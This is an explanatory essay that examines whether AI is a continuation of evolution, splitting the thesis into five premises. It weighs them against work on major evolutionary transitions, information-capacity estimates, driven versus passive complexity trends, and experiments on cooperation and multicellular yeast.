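# Is AI a continuation of evolution? The arguments, and what they say about where AI is heading

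## What it means to say that AI continues evolution

The continuation thesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) arises from the same process that produced life, brains and human culture. On this view, self-copying molecules gave rise to cells, cells gave rise to animals with brains, one of those animals developed language and technology, and its technology now includes machines that write and reason. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, is one of the main defenders of the thesis today. The announcement of a talk he gave at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes life, brains and AI as "stages in an ongoing process".

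Some people infer from this that AI will keep advancing ever faster, some that nobody can stop it, and some that humanity should welcome it as an heir. These inferences are easier to judge if we break the thesis into the separate claims it depends on.

### The five premises

The full argument runs as follows:

1. Over the long run, evolution has produced more information processing and more cooperation.
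2. This made a tool-making species likely. "Tool-making" here means building up technology over generations, as humans do, and not merely using or shaping objects, as some crows and apes do.
3. Such a species was likely to build AI.
4. AI belongs to the same process as life and culture.
5. The long-run trend therefore tells us something about AI's future.

Someone can accept some of these premises and reject others. A biologist can agree that the most complex organisms have become more complex and still think that humans were a fluke. Someone else can think that tool-makers were likely but that most of them would never develop computers. A third person could accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, because even if beavers were always going to build dams, a dam is not a descendant of a beaver. The fifth premise needs its own argument, because a trend can hold for a very long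 time and then reach a limit.

The premises also support conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that AI has evolutionary precursors, which is clearly true because brains evolved and people used them to build computers. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) identifies a closer link, which is that human cultural evolution generated the data used to train the most capable AI systems. But teaspoons have evolutionary precursors too, so having them is not enough to support conclusions about AI's future.

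"AI was to be expected" is a much stronger claim. It needs premises 2 and 3, which are both about probability, and the probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a planet like Earth had an even chance of producing a tool-making species, and that species had an even chance of building AI. Then AI would appear on only one in four such planets.

The claim that AI cannot be stopped is about what people can do now, and how likely AI was to arise does not settle it. Epidemics were probably to be expected once people crowded into cities, yet vaccination wiped out smallpox. AI could also be the product of very unlikely events and still be very hard to stop.

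### The biology behind the argument

Natural selection requires three conditions. The members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differences in reproduction). When all three hold, the population changes over generations without anyone planning it. None of the conditions requires DNA, so in principle they could apply to things other than organisms.

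In 1860, a year after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the American botanist Asa Gray applied Darwin's theory to boats. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, reprints the passage. In his example, owners alter a rig or a rudder, keep the versions that work and stop using the others, until one primitive boat has given rise to skiffs, sloops and other types. Gray wrote that the variations would pass down the generations "if boats could engender", but boats don't reproduce.

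The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, finds much the same gap in today's AI. Developers retrain and update a system, and its improvements carry over into the next version, but the system does not reproduce. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent" and compares it to Lamarckian inheritance, in which traits acquired during life pass to the next generation. He thinks the gap could close, because evolvable AI, meaning systems that copy themselves with inherited variation and are subject to selection, would meet all three conditions.

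Natural selection explains how populations adapt. It does not by itself predict that life will become more complex, and bacteria have done very well without becoming animals. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that complexity rose in some lineages through a series of "major transitions". *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives their list of eight, with what each one started from:

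| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Replicating molecules in compartments |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes |
| RNA | DNA and protein |
| Prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) |
| Asexual populations | Sexual populations |
| Protists (mostly single-celled eukaryotes) | Multicellular life |
| Individuals | Colonies |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language |

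*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes the two criteria Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used for major transitions. The main one is that a major transition changes how organisms store information and pass it on. The other is that entities that could once replicate independently can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger unit. For example, the ancestors of the eukaryotic cell were at least one bacterium and one archaeon (another kind of simple cell), and each could originally live and reproduce alone.

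Critics objected that the list lacked unity because some entries meet only one of the two criteria. Mills and colleagues note that human society is one such entry. Language changed how information passes between generations, but people did not fuse into a larger organism. Much later work has therefore focused on transitions in individuality, which satisfy the reproduction criterion. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry (2015) revised the list but kept both criteria, arguing that it would be surprising if evolution's major achievements all fitted along one dimension.

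This dispute matters for AI because AI does much better on the informational criterion than on the other. In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, the physicist Qi (2026) counts three great changes in what carries complex information on Earth: life, with DNA and RNA; human language; and now AI. He argues that AI is new because it can copy know-how, the practical judgment that textbooks mostly leave out and that people could previously pass on only through apprenticeship and long collaboration. If Qi is right, AI has a fair claim to be a major transition in the informational sense, but it would not follow that AI is a new kind of reproducing individual or that its arrival was likely.

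It also would not follow that AI must replace anything. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes Victorian writers who expected machines to supplant people, but major transitions in biology offer little support for a rule that new forms replace old ones. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler and more complex forms come to coexist. Szathmáry likewise confines the rise in complexity to certain lineages and accepts that prokaryotes still dominate the planet. The Conversation's *All animal intelligence was shaped by just 5 leaps in brain evolution* similarly describes five types of brain, each suited to a different way of life, and rejects the picture of a ladder with humans at the top. Premise 1 is therefore wrong about life in general and defensible only as a statement about the most complex forms of life.

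Premise 2 depends on two further ideas, convergent evolution and contingency. Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait, which suggests that the trait is fairly easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues cite image-forming eyes, which evolved perhaps 40 times. An outcome is contingent if it depends on accidents that could have gone otherwise. Biologists often suspect contingency when a trait, such as the complex eukaryotic cell, seems to have appeared only once. They can be wrong, because other lineages may have evolved the trait and then died out. Mills and colleagues argue that something like humans may have been a probable outcome of Earth's history, but they decline to call *Homo sapiens* in particular inevitable.

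Our existence is poor evidence of how common intelligent life is, because of an observation selection effect. Observers always find themselves in a place where observers evolved, so we would see intelligent life in our past whether it is common in the universe or extremely rare. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect, and two of the rival rules are the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption.

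### Three kinds of momentum

People discussing AI's future often appeal to its "momentum". The word can refer to three different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The first is that a trend will persist. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas discuss such a trend in *What Is Intelligence?*, a public conversation about the latter's book of the same name. Agüera y Arcas thinks that big changes are arriving more and more often because new things come from combining old ones, as when someone tied a stone point to a stick and made a spear. The more things there are, the more combinations become possible. That is a reason to expect acceleration while the ingredients last, but it does not show how long they will last. Agüera y Arcas estimates that neural computing could become about a thousand times more efficient. He concedes that exponential growth in use would use up even that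 gain, though he expects AI to help find new sources of energy.

The second claim is that competition drives development. The English writer Samuel Butler described something close to this in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler imagined humans and machines evolving together under market pressure, with people investing enormous labour in better machines because they believed it served their interests. A mill owner who refuses to buy a faster loom loses customers to one who buys it, regardless of either owner's opinion of the machine.

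The third claim is that sunk investment and dependence make a development hard to stop. Butler had made this claim earlier, in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He called for the destruction of every machine and anticipated the objection that this was impossible. If it was, he wrote, "the mischief is already done", meaning that people already depended too much on machines to get rid of them.

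Each claim could fail for a different reason. A technical or physical limit could end a trend even if every company were racing to continue it. An agreement that rivals could verify might remove the competitive pressure, but it would not reduce dependence. A hospital that could not run without its software would still need it after the agreement took effect.

### Who has held the claim

In an 1863 letter published under the pseudonym Cellarius, Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler forms. He traced pocket watches, for example, back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, usefulness to people plays the role for machines that natural selection plays in nature. Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", who would keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs. He also saw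 that reproduction was a difficulty for this view, since machines still relied on people to make more of them.

Butler's later versions differ, and scholars still argue over whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. In an 1865 essay, he describes machines as extra limbs that extend the human body. In *Erewhon*, they are closer to parasites, and Butler answers the reproduction problem by arguing that machines breed collectively. He reasoned that plants that need bees to pollinate them still count as reproducing, so machines that need other machines and people should too.

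The twentieth-century versions emphasize different premises. In *The Phenomenon of Man* (published posthumously in 1955), Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, described evolution as an ascent from matter through life to thought. He expected human minds to join in a "noosphere", a layer of thought around the planet, and eventually to reach a point of unity that he called Omega. This is the most ambitious form of premise 1 because it gives the trend a destination, and it goes well beyond the theory of natural selection. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, was more concerned with premises 4 and 5. In *Mind Children* (1988), he presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would eventually outgrow their biological parents.

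Robert Wright, an American journalist, argued in *Nonzero* (2000) that cooperation drives the growth of complexity, because both organisms and societies keep finding arrangements from which all parties can gain. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, adopted something like premise 3 in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He treated technology as a single system that extends the self-organisation of life, and argued that its broad course is nearly inevitable, though its details are not.

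Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness*, argues that life is computational. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what an organism needs in order to reproduce: instructions for building itself, a mechanism that reads and carries out the instructions, and a way to copy them. DNA turned out to be the instructions, and ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, the builder. Agüera y Arcas points out that von Neumann's description also fits a general-purpose computer made of the same material that it manipulates. He says brains are computational too, and Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) quotes him insisting that he does not mean this as a metaphor.

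His group at Google has also run an experiment on how such computation might begin. *AI Is Evolving*, by Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, describes a "soup" of random 64-byte strings, in which eight of the 256 possible byte values act as instructions in a very simple programming language. The computer repeatedly picks two strings, joins them, runs the result as a program, separates them and puts them back. Little happens for a long time, but after a few million interactions, strings appear that copy themselves. This suggests that replication can arise without anyone designing a replicator. But the experimenters supplied the programming language and the machinery that runs it, and the experiment does not show that copying leads to intelligence.

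Agüera y Arcas thinks complexity grows mainly through symbiogenesis, the merger of separate organisms into a new whole. He and Manyika argue that each merger of living things increased the potential computing power of the result. He sees AI as the next merger, between humans and their machines, and in the conversation with Bratton he agrees to call it a "ninth stage" after the eight identified in 1995. The criterion he suggests is how big a deal the change is on a planetary scale. This is much looser than either of the 1995 criteria, since an asteroid impact could also meet it.

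He has a more substantial argument for premise 4, the claim that AI belongs to the same process as life. Cochlear implants, he observes, are in a sense reproducing, since there are more of them each year. They cannot do it alone, but neither can a kidney, and in both cases a larger living system reproduces them. The argument is weakest on inheritance, because a kidney and the rest of the body develop from the same fertilised egg and pass on their genes together, whereas an implant, its wearer and the factory that made it have no common line of descent. Rainey would require one before calling the combination an evolving individual. In *Darwin in the machine*, Nugen worries that when researchers present AI to the public as a species under evolutionary pressure, they can make software seem more separate and autonomous than it is.

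Unlike Butler and Moravec, Agüera y Arcas does not expect machines to become humanity's successors. He thinks the idea that a new kind of entity must displace the old one wrongly applies the logic of two monkeys fighting over a mate to relations between species. Bacteria gained new places to live when more complex cells appeared, and he expects humans to persist in a similar way, though he grants that the history of life includes die-offs and collapses. He also thinks the trend leaves the details open. Once glass-blowing, filaments and electric current were available, about a dozen inventors came up with the light bulb at around the same time, but their bulbs differed in shape and fitting. He argues that some version of the bulb was going to be invented, but that the choice of which one became standard affected everything later built on it.

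## The long-run growth of information storage and processing

Premise 1 has two halves, one about information processing and one about cooperation. People who defend the first half usually point to a sequence from genes through nervous systems, language and writing to digital computers. In *Information in the Biosphere*, Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) estimate how long the steps in a version of this sequence took. After DNA replaced RNA as the store of genetic information, cells with nuclei took about a billion years to appear, and animals with nervous systems took roughly another two billion. Language took another 500 million years, writing another 100,000 and the printing press another 4,500. The share of humanity's recorded information held in digital formats later rose from less than 1% to more than 99% in under thirty years.

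It is hard to say what quantity a graph of these steps would show on its vertical axis. Listed this way, they still look like points on a single accelerating curve, like the inventor Ray Kurzweil's chart of milestones.

### What changes at each step

Storage keeps information over time, transmission moves it from one place or individual to another, and processing uses it to produce something new, such as a decision or an answer. A library stores a great deal and processes nothing. The steps in the usual sequence improved different things:

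| Step | What it stores | How copying works | How fast the contents change | What does the processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Sequences of DNA letters | Cells copy their DNA before dividing, with about one error per 100 million to 10 billion letters | Over many generations | The cell, which switches genes on and off |
| Nervous systems | Learned behaviour | No direct copying: another animal has to learn the same thing | Within seconds, or over a lifetime | The nervous system itself |
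| Language | Whatever people can put into words | One person speaks and another remembers, often inaccurately | Within a conversation | Human brains |
| Writing | Text | Scribes make some errors, printing presses far fewer | As fast as people can write and publish | Human brains |
| Digital computers | Bits | Machines copy almost perfectly | Within fractions of a second | Human brains and, increasingly, machines |

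Genes were mainly an advance in storage and copying. Turney (2018) explains in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* that the first self-copying molecules probably had only "limited heredity". Almost any change to such a molecule would have stopped it from copying itself, so selection had few variants to work on. Genes can vary almost without limit and still be copied. DNA also improved on RNA, which has one copying error per 10,000 to one million letters, according to Gillings and colleagues.

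Nervous systems improved processing. An animal can learn in an afternoon what its genes might take thousands of generations to encode, but what it learns is lost when it dies unless another animal picks it up. A brain without language is therefore much worse than DNA at passing information down the generations. Language mainly improved transmission and writing mainly improved storage, but human brains still had to do the processing.

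Computers improved all three, but at different times. Qi argues that earlier information technology greatly improved storage, transmission and retrieval but left interpretation and judgment to people. On his account, machines began to take part in that deeper kind of processing only when large language models arrived, decades after they took over storage.

The choice of steps also varies with the author's purpose. *Broadening Ontologization Design* (Partridge, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) goes from brains to speech, writing, printing and computing in order to put a method for organising business data into historical context. Someone more interested in processing might leave out writing and printing, and the gaps between the remaining steps would look quite different.

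### Attempts to measure it

Most comparisons between life and technology draw on *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), which estimated that humanity could store 2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes in 2007 (a 29 followed by 19 zeros). Storage capacity had been growing by 23% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28% and general-purpose computing by 58%. At these rates, storage would grow about 8-fold in ten years and computing nearly 100-fold.

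*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) estimates that all the DNA on Earth contains 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, give or take about two thirds. It multiplies the estimated number of cells in each major group of organisms by the group's average genome size, then adds up the results. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, or a quarter of a byte, to record, and the total comes to about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes.

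That figure counts every copy of every genome, which greatly affects the comparison with digital storage. Gillings and colleagues put digital storage in 2014 at about 5 × 10²¹ bytes, some 500 times the genetic information in all living humans if each person's genome is counted once. If every cell's copy is counted, a single adult carries about 10²³ bits of DNA, according to Hilbert and López (quoted in Mother Jones, 2011), which is more than all the world's digital devices held in 2014. With every copy counted, the figures in *Information in the Biosphere* give the biosphere more than two quadrillion times as much information as digital storage, although the paper's abstract claims that digital information has reached "a similar magnitude" to the information in the biosphere.

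Gillings and colleagues also project when digital storage will catch up, assuming it grows by 30 to 38% a year. Closing the gap between 5 × 10²¹ and 1.3 × 10³⁷ would take about 51 doublings. At 30% growth, storage would double every 2.6 years and reach parity in about 135 years. At 38%, it would double every 2.2 years and reach parity in about 110. Counting from 2014, parity would arrive between roughly 2124 and 2149.

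Uncertainty about the amount of DNA hardly affects this result. If the Earth held only a third as much DNA as Landenmark and colleagues estimate, parity would come about four years sooner. The growth rate matters far more. At the 23% a year that Hilbert and López found for all stored information, digital and analogue, parity would take about 170 years. Their measurements cover only 1986 to 2007, so the projection extends two decades of data over more than a century. Growth also faces physical obstacles. Landenmark and colleagues put the weight of all DNA at about 50 billion tonnes, so a store with the same capacity would weigh that much even if it held as much information per tonne as DNA. Gillings and colleagues themselves say that continued growth will need more energy or a major technical innovation.

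Even if machines reached parity with life, they would not necessarily hold as much useful information. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, illustrates this with two fourteen-letter strings, "hellohowareyou" and "oooyhaerlelhwu". They contain the same letters, so they have the same Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how much information a set of symbols could carry, but only the first means anything to an English speaker. Sherwin concludes that how informative something is depends on a recipient that can use it.

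Landenmark and colleagues defend counting every copy on the grounds that even genetically identical organisms interact with different surroundings, and that a species needs a minimum number of members to survive. This is reasonable for describing the biosphere but much less helpful for premise 1. On their figures, plants hold about two thirds of the world's DNA and animals less than 1%, so bytes of DNA don't track the kind of information processing that leads to AI.

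Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, measure transmission instead. For the biosphere, they consider prokaryotes living in biofilms, which are layers of cells that stick together on surfaces. They multiply four numbers:

- 7 × 10²⁹ cells
- 6 neighbours that each cell can signal to
- 0.4% of cells communicating at any moment
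- 0.0001 bits per second between each pair

In one model, the biosphere transmits about 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits of information per second. The model uses internet traffic to represent the technosphere (human-made systems). That traffic was an estimated 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second in 2017. If it keeps growing by 26% a year, it will overtake the biosphere's rate in about 2113.

Lingam and colleagues stress that this is an order-of-magnitude estimate and that they have little evidence for the last two numbers in the list. Some laboratory work suggests that bacteria can take in or send information at up to 0.01 bits per second, which would delay the crossing by about 20 years. Leaving out animals and plants may matter more. Gillings and colleagues cite estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ synaptic operations (signals passing between nerve cells) per second in one human brain. If each carried a single bit, the signals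 inside eight billion human brains would exceed the bacterial total. Human speech is only about 3 × 10¹¹ bits per second in the model, less than a trillionth of the figure for bacteria. Language has clearly changed the world more than that tiny share would imply, so its importance must lie in what people say to each other rather than in the number of bits.

Lingam and colleagues find it intriguing that storage and transmission both cross over about a century from now. I don't read much into this, because the two projections measure different things and both depend on growth rates holding steady for generations.

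Processing is the hardest of the three to compare. Landenmark and colleagues use transcription, the step in which a cell copies DNA into RNA, as a stand-in for computing. If cells were transcribing all the world's DNA at once, at 30 letters a second, the biosphere would perform more than 10³⁹ operations per second. Cells actually transcribe only an unknown fraction of it, and copying one letter is not much like executing one computer instruction. Hilbert and López counted 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second on the world's general-purpose computers in 2007. That already exceeded the highest estimate of nerve impulses per second in one human brain, although all those computers together could not have held an ordinary conversation.

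These numbers also have a more basic limitation as support for premise 1, which is that none of them shows how biological information processing changed over billions of years. The technology figures cover a few decades, and the biosphere figures describe only the present. To trace that change, we need evidence about the history of life and a way to tell what kind of trend it shows.

### Driven and passive trends

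A trend is driven if something pushes most lineages in the same direction. It is passive if lineages change in either direction but can't fall below a lower limit, so the average rises even without a push.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the growth of complexity is passive. In an article for Scientific American, he wrote that chemistry and physics force life to begin beside a "left wall", the simplest form that could exist and leave fossils. From there, a lineage that changed much could only become more complex. A few did, and they extended the right-hand tail of the distribution. Many others became simpler, but this is easy to miss because other simple organisms already existed. The most common level of complexity has always been that of bacteria. Gould (2001) adds in *The Pattern of Life's History* that life was exclusively single-celled for five sixths of its history,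 which is a long time if evolution has a drive towards complexity.

In a toy example, a lineage moves one step up or down in complexity at random but can't fall below its starting level. On average, it will be about 8 steps above that level after 100 steps and about 80 above it after 10,000. Complexity brings no advantage here, and the average rises only because the lineage can't go below where it started. The rise also slows over time, since a hundred times as many steps take the lineage only ten times as far. Real lineages need not follow this pattern. *Evolutionary Trends*, an overview in the journal *Evolution: Education and Outreach*, illustrates a passive trend in body size in which increases tend to be larger in larger species.

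The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea set out ways to tell passive trends from driven ones. The easiest is to check whether the simplest members of a group become more complex along with the rest. If they do, something is probably driving the whole group towards greater complexity. If the minimum stays the same, the trend is more likely to be passive. Researchers can also examine a smaller branch of the group that lies well above the minimum. In a passive trend, that branch should be spread fairly evenly around its average, whereas in a driven trend it should have the same long upper tail as the whole group.

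The most direct test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how many descendants are more complex and how many are simpler. *Evolutionary Trends* points out that the ancestors must not be too close to the minimum possible complexity, because the descendants of a very simple organism will probably be more complex under either kind of trend.

Life as a whole looks passive by the first test, because bacteria are still here and still simple. That isn't conclusive, since something could push most animals towards greater complexity without affecting bacteria. But many lineages have become simpler. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites descended from relatives of jellyfish, have lost their nervous systems entirely. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have lost most of their genes. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from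 Indonesia, may be a human example. Its brain was about the size of a chimpanzee's, and *The inevitable social brain* (2010), a blog post, suggests that the species may show how well animals can do without a brain that uses a lot of energy.

Microbes also remain dominant, at least by number. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that there are about 200 prokaryotic cells for every plant cell, and tens of thousands for every animal cell. But plants contain most of the carbon in living things, about 450 of 550 billion tonnes, according to figures used in *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life*. Gould was right that bacteria never gave way to more complex life, but complex life is more than a thin tail by mass.

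A passive trend across all of life can contain driven trends. *Evolutionary Trends* describes how this can happen when some groups are pushed up and others down. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, developed a method for dividing a trend into driven and passive portions, and applied it to the size of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, a group of shelled sea animals. So even if life as a whole has no upward drive, there could still be a drive towards bigger brains in some animals.

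The evidence on brains is mixed. *Origin and evolution of large brains in toothed whales* (Marino, McShea and Uhen, 2004) traces brain size relative to body size over 47 million years and reports two increases, one when toothed whales first appeared and another with the origin of the group that includes dolphins and porpoises. Other researchers have found no overall trend in toothed whales. Part of the difficulty is that the first increase came with a fall in body size, which makes a brain relatively larger even if the brain itself doesn't grow. Carleton University describes a comparison of primates, bats and carnivores in which selection on body size, rather than on brains, explained much of the change in relative brain size.

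Our ancestors are a better candidate for a driven trend. *The inevitable social brain* notes that Neanderthal skulls became larger over time, as did those of African populations, which suggests a common cause. But a drive that lasted two million years in one small branch of the primates does not establish a general tendency of evolution.

The two kinds of trend justify different predictions. If a force pushed most primates towards greater intelligence and is still acting, we could reasonably expect intelligence to keep increasing. If the trend was passive, McShea argued, a species far above the lower limit on intelligence, such as ours, would be as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

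### Is a rising maximum enough?

A defender of the continuation thesis can accept Gould's argument without giving up the thesis. It took only one species to build computers, so the thesis requires only that the most capable lineage became more capable, whatever happened to the average or most common one. A passive trend can produce that, because as lineages multiply and spread out, the most extreme of them will tend to get further from the floor.

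I think this reply answers the point about bacteria. Their success doesn't count against a rising maximum, just as the number of people who never run doesn't count against faster marathon records. The modest version of premise 1 is therefore still defensible, because it is only about the most complex forms of life.

It doesn't support the thesis much, because random spread raises the maximum of many traits and doesn't favor intelligence. The largest known animal genome has at least twenty times as many letters as the human one, but only humans have built computers. Random spread could also have raised the maximum in some other direction, or much more slowly. Turney argues that variation, heredity and selection are not enough for evolution to keep producing new things, and that parts must also be able to merge, separate and cooperate. But he makes a related distinction, saying explicitly that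 he is looking for conditions that make major transitions possible, not probable.

A maximum can also fall, because it may depend on very few lineages. Horses show how much our view of a trend can depend on which lineages survive. They stayed fairly small for their first 35 million years. Later, some lineages grew, some stayed the same size and some shrank. If only a dwarf lineage had survived, nobody would describe horse evolution as a steady increase in size.

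The largest difficulty is in connecting the biological trend to the technological one. The growth of digital storage looks driven under McShea's simplest test, because the minimum has risen along with the maximum. The smallest hard drive on sale today holds far more than the largest of the 1980s. Storage grows because customers want more of it and companies compete to sell it. If biological complexity instead spread passively, then a chart that runs from genes to data centres joins two trends with different causes. The length of the biological trend is then no evidence that the digital one will last, so a forecast of computing has to rest on factors such as demand, the cost of chips and the supply of electricity.

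## The long-run growth of cooperation

The other half of premise 1 is that cooperation has grown over the long run. Trillions of cells work together in a human body, and most types of these cells contain the descendants of bacteria that once lived alone. People, in turn, live in states with millions of members. Biologists can describe fairly precisely what changed at some of these steps toward cooperation, and they have recreated the beginnings of one in the laboratory.

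### How many organisms become one

In a transition in individuality, units that once reproduced alone come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Animal bodies arose this way. Cells that stick together may benefit, for example by forming a clump too big for a predator to swallow. Corning and Szathmáry (2015) call such joint effects synergy and argue that they have been a major cause of growing complexity.

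Grouping also makes cheating possible. A cell that uses the group's food to divide as fast as possible will leave more descendants than its restrained neighbours, at least until the group dies. Rainey (2023) points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that cancer cells do this. Bodies therefore need ways to suppress conflict. Turney's example is the immune system, which removes cancerous cells.

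With conflict under control, cells can specialise. Some digest food, some carry signals, and only eggs and sperm pass genes to the next generation. Eventually the parts can no longer reproduce alone. A liver cell's genes, for example, can spread only if the body has children. From then on, according to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, natural selection acts on the whole rather than on each part separately.

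These steps can overlap. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* divides the process into forming a group, maintaining it and transforming it into an individual, but doesn't treat the three as a strict sequence. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that cooperation, division of labour and the suppression of conflict reinforce one another.

How the process starts is harder to explain. Groups can evolve by natural selection only if they reproduce and their offspring resemble them. But reproduction is itself a complicated ability, and selection among reproducing groups can't explain how groups began to reproduce. Rainey suggests that the surroundings can at first provide a way for groups to reproduce. He imagines bacteria forming mats around separate reeds in a pond. When one mat dies, cells drift over from another and start a new mat around the empty reed. The surviving mat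 has in effect had offspring, although its cells never evolved any way of producing them.

Rainey also reports an experiment in which selection among groups overrode selection among cells. Each of 60 small wells began with an equal mixture of two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other green, which together look yellow. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded half of the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they picked the survivors at random, green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds, because they grow faster. When they kept the yellowest communities, the mixture lasted. The experimenters served the same function as the reeds by keeping the groups apart and determining which ones reproduced.

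### When selection favours helping

It can seem odd that natural selection would ever produce a cell that gives up reproducing. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how it can. A gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene.

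Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that a relative can have three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so rb is 1.5. This is more than the one offspring given up, so selection favours helping. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so rb is 0.375 and selection works against helping. Selection would favour helping a cousin only if the cousin gained more than eight offspring.

The cells in a body are an extreme case because they descend from a single fertilised egg, so apart from new mutations they are genetically identical and r is 1. Selection then favours any help that increases the recipient's reproduction by more than it reduces the helper's. A skin cell that dies without descendants loses little in evolutionary terms if it helps an egg cell with the same genes.

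In honeybee colonies, where relatedness is lower, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If the queen has mated only once, a worker has a relatedness of 1/2 to her own sons but 1/4 to the queen's sons, so workers and the queen have different interests in whose sons the colony raises. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* describes a proposal to count a colony as a single organism only in the respects in which its members' interests agree. Foraging would qualify, but the division of food between male and female young would not. The paper argues that even this proposal is too generous, because conflict over one trait can also spoil traits on which all members' interests agree.

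Kinship can't explain the union of a cell and its mitochondria, since their ancestors belonged to different groups of microbes. Biologists call unions of unlike partners "egalitarian" transitions and unions of similar units, such as the cells of a body, "fraternal" ones. Unlike partners have more to offer each other at the start, because each can do something the other can't, but they also have more reason to exploit each other.

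The partners stay together because their reproduction becomes linked. Mitochondria supply the host cell with energy and receive proteins in return. They reach the next generation inside the host's reproductive cells, so a mitochondrion that kills its host usually leaves no descendants. Turney adds that some mitochondrial genes moved into the host's genome, which left the partners unable to separate. Aphids have a similar arrangement with *Buchnera*, bacteria that live inside their cells and pass from mother to offspring.

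Most cooperation never goes this far. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, emphasise that not every cooperative group is on its way to a transition. Wolves could go on hunting in packs for millions of years without any wolf becoming a specialised part of the pack, as a liver is of a body.

### Multicellular yeast

Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, tested how hard the first steps toward multicellularity are. They grew brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Each day they let the yeast settle in liquid and started the next day's culture from the part that sank fastest. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so this favored cells that stuck together. The science writer Carl Zimmer reports in *watching bodies evolve* that all ten flasks ended up with snowflake-shaped clusters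 of hundreds of cells.

According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, a single mutation is enough to make yeast grow in snowflake-like clusters. The mutation disables a gene called *ACE2*, so that new cells stay attached to their mothers, and clusters can appear in as little as seven days. When a cluster grows too large, mechanical strain breaks off a branch, which becomes a new cluster. Because of the way clusters branch, all the cells in a broken-off piece descend from the one at its base. The new cluster is therefore normally a clone, with a relatedness of 1, and needs no special defences against cheats.

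After two months, some cells were killing themselves, and the dead cells created weak points where branches could break off. National Geographic's *How I became we, which became I again* compares the cells that died to body cells, which die with the individual, and the surviving cells to eggs and sperm. The comparison accurately describes which cells leave descendants, but the division of labour is still very simple because one group contributes only by dying.

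A later comparison, *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, tested whether it matters that the clusters are clones. It put 40 populations through 24 weeks of the same kind of selection. Some were snowflake yeast, and others were a sticky yeast whose cells clump together with whichever cells are nearby. The sticky yeast became 12 times faster at settling, and the snowflakes 1.3 times faster. But selection shifted from cells to groups only in the snowflakes. The sticky yeast owed most of its success to cells that divided faster, and its groups got better at settling without becoming individuals.

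The result also holds in a second species, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, a dairy yeast that has evolved separately from brewer's yeast for about 100 million years. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that clusters appeared in all ten *K. lactis* populations within about 70 generations, although single cells that benefited from the clusters without joining them also persisted. Wang, Driscoll and Travisano (2024), in *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution in two budding yeast*, found *ACE2* mutations in this species too.

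Yeasts may have had multicellular ancestors, so these experiments may have revived an old ability. Ratcliff, Herron and colleagues answered this objection by evolving clusters in a single-celled alga with no known multicellular ancestor (*Experimental evolution of an alternating uni- and multicellular life cycle in Chlamydomonas*, 2013).

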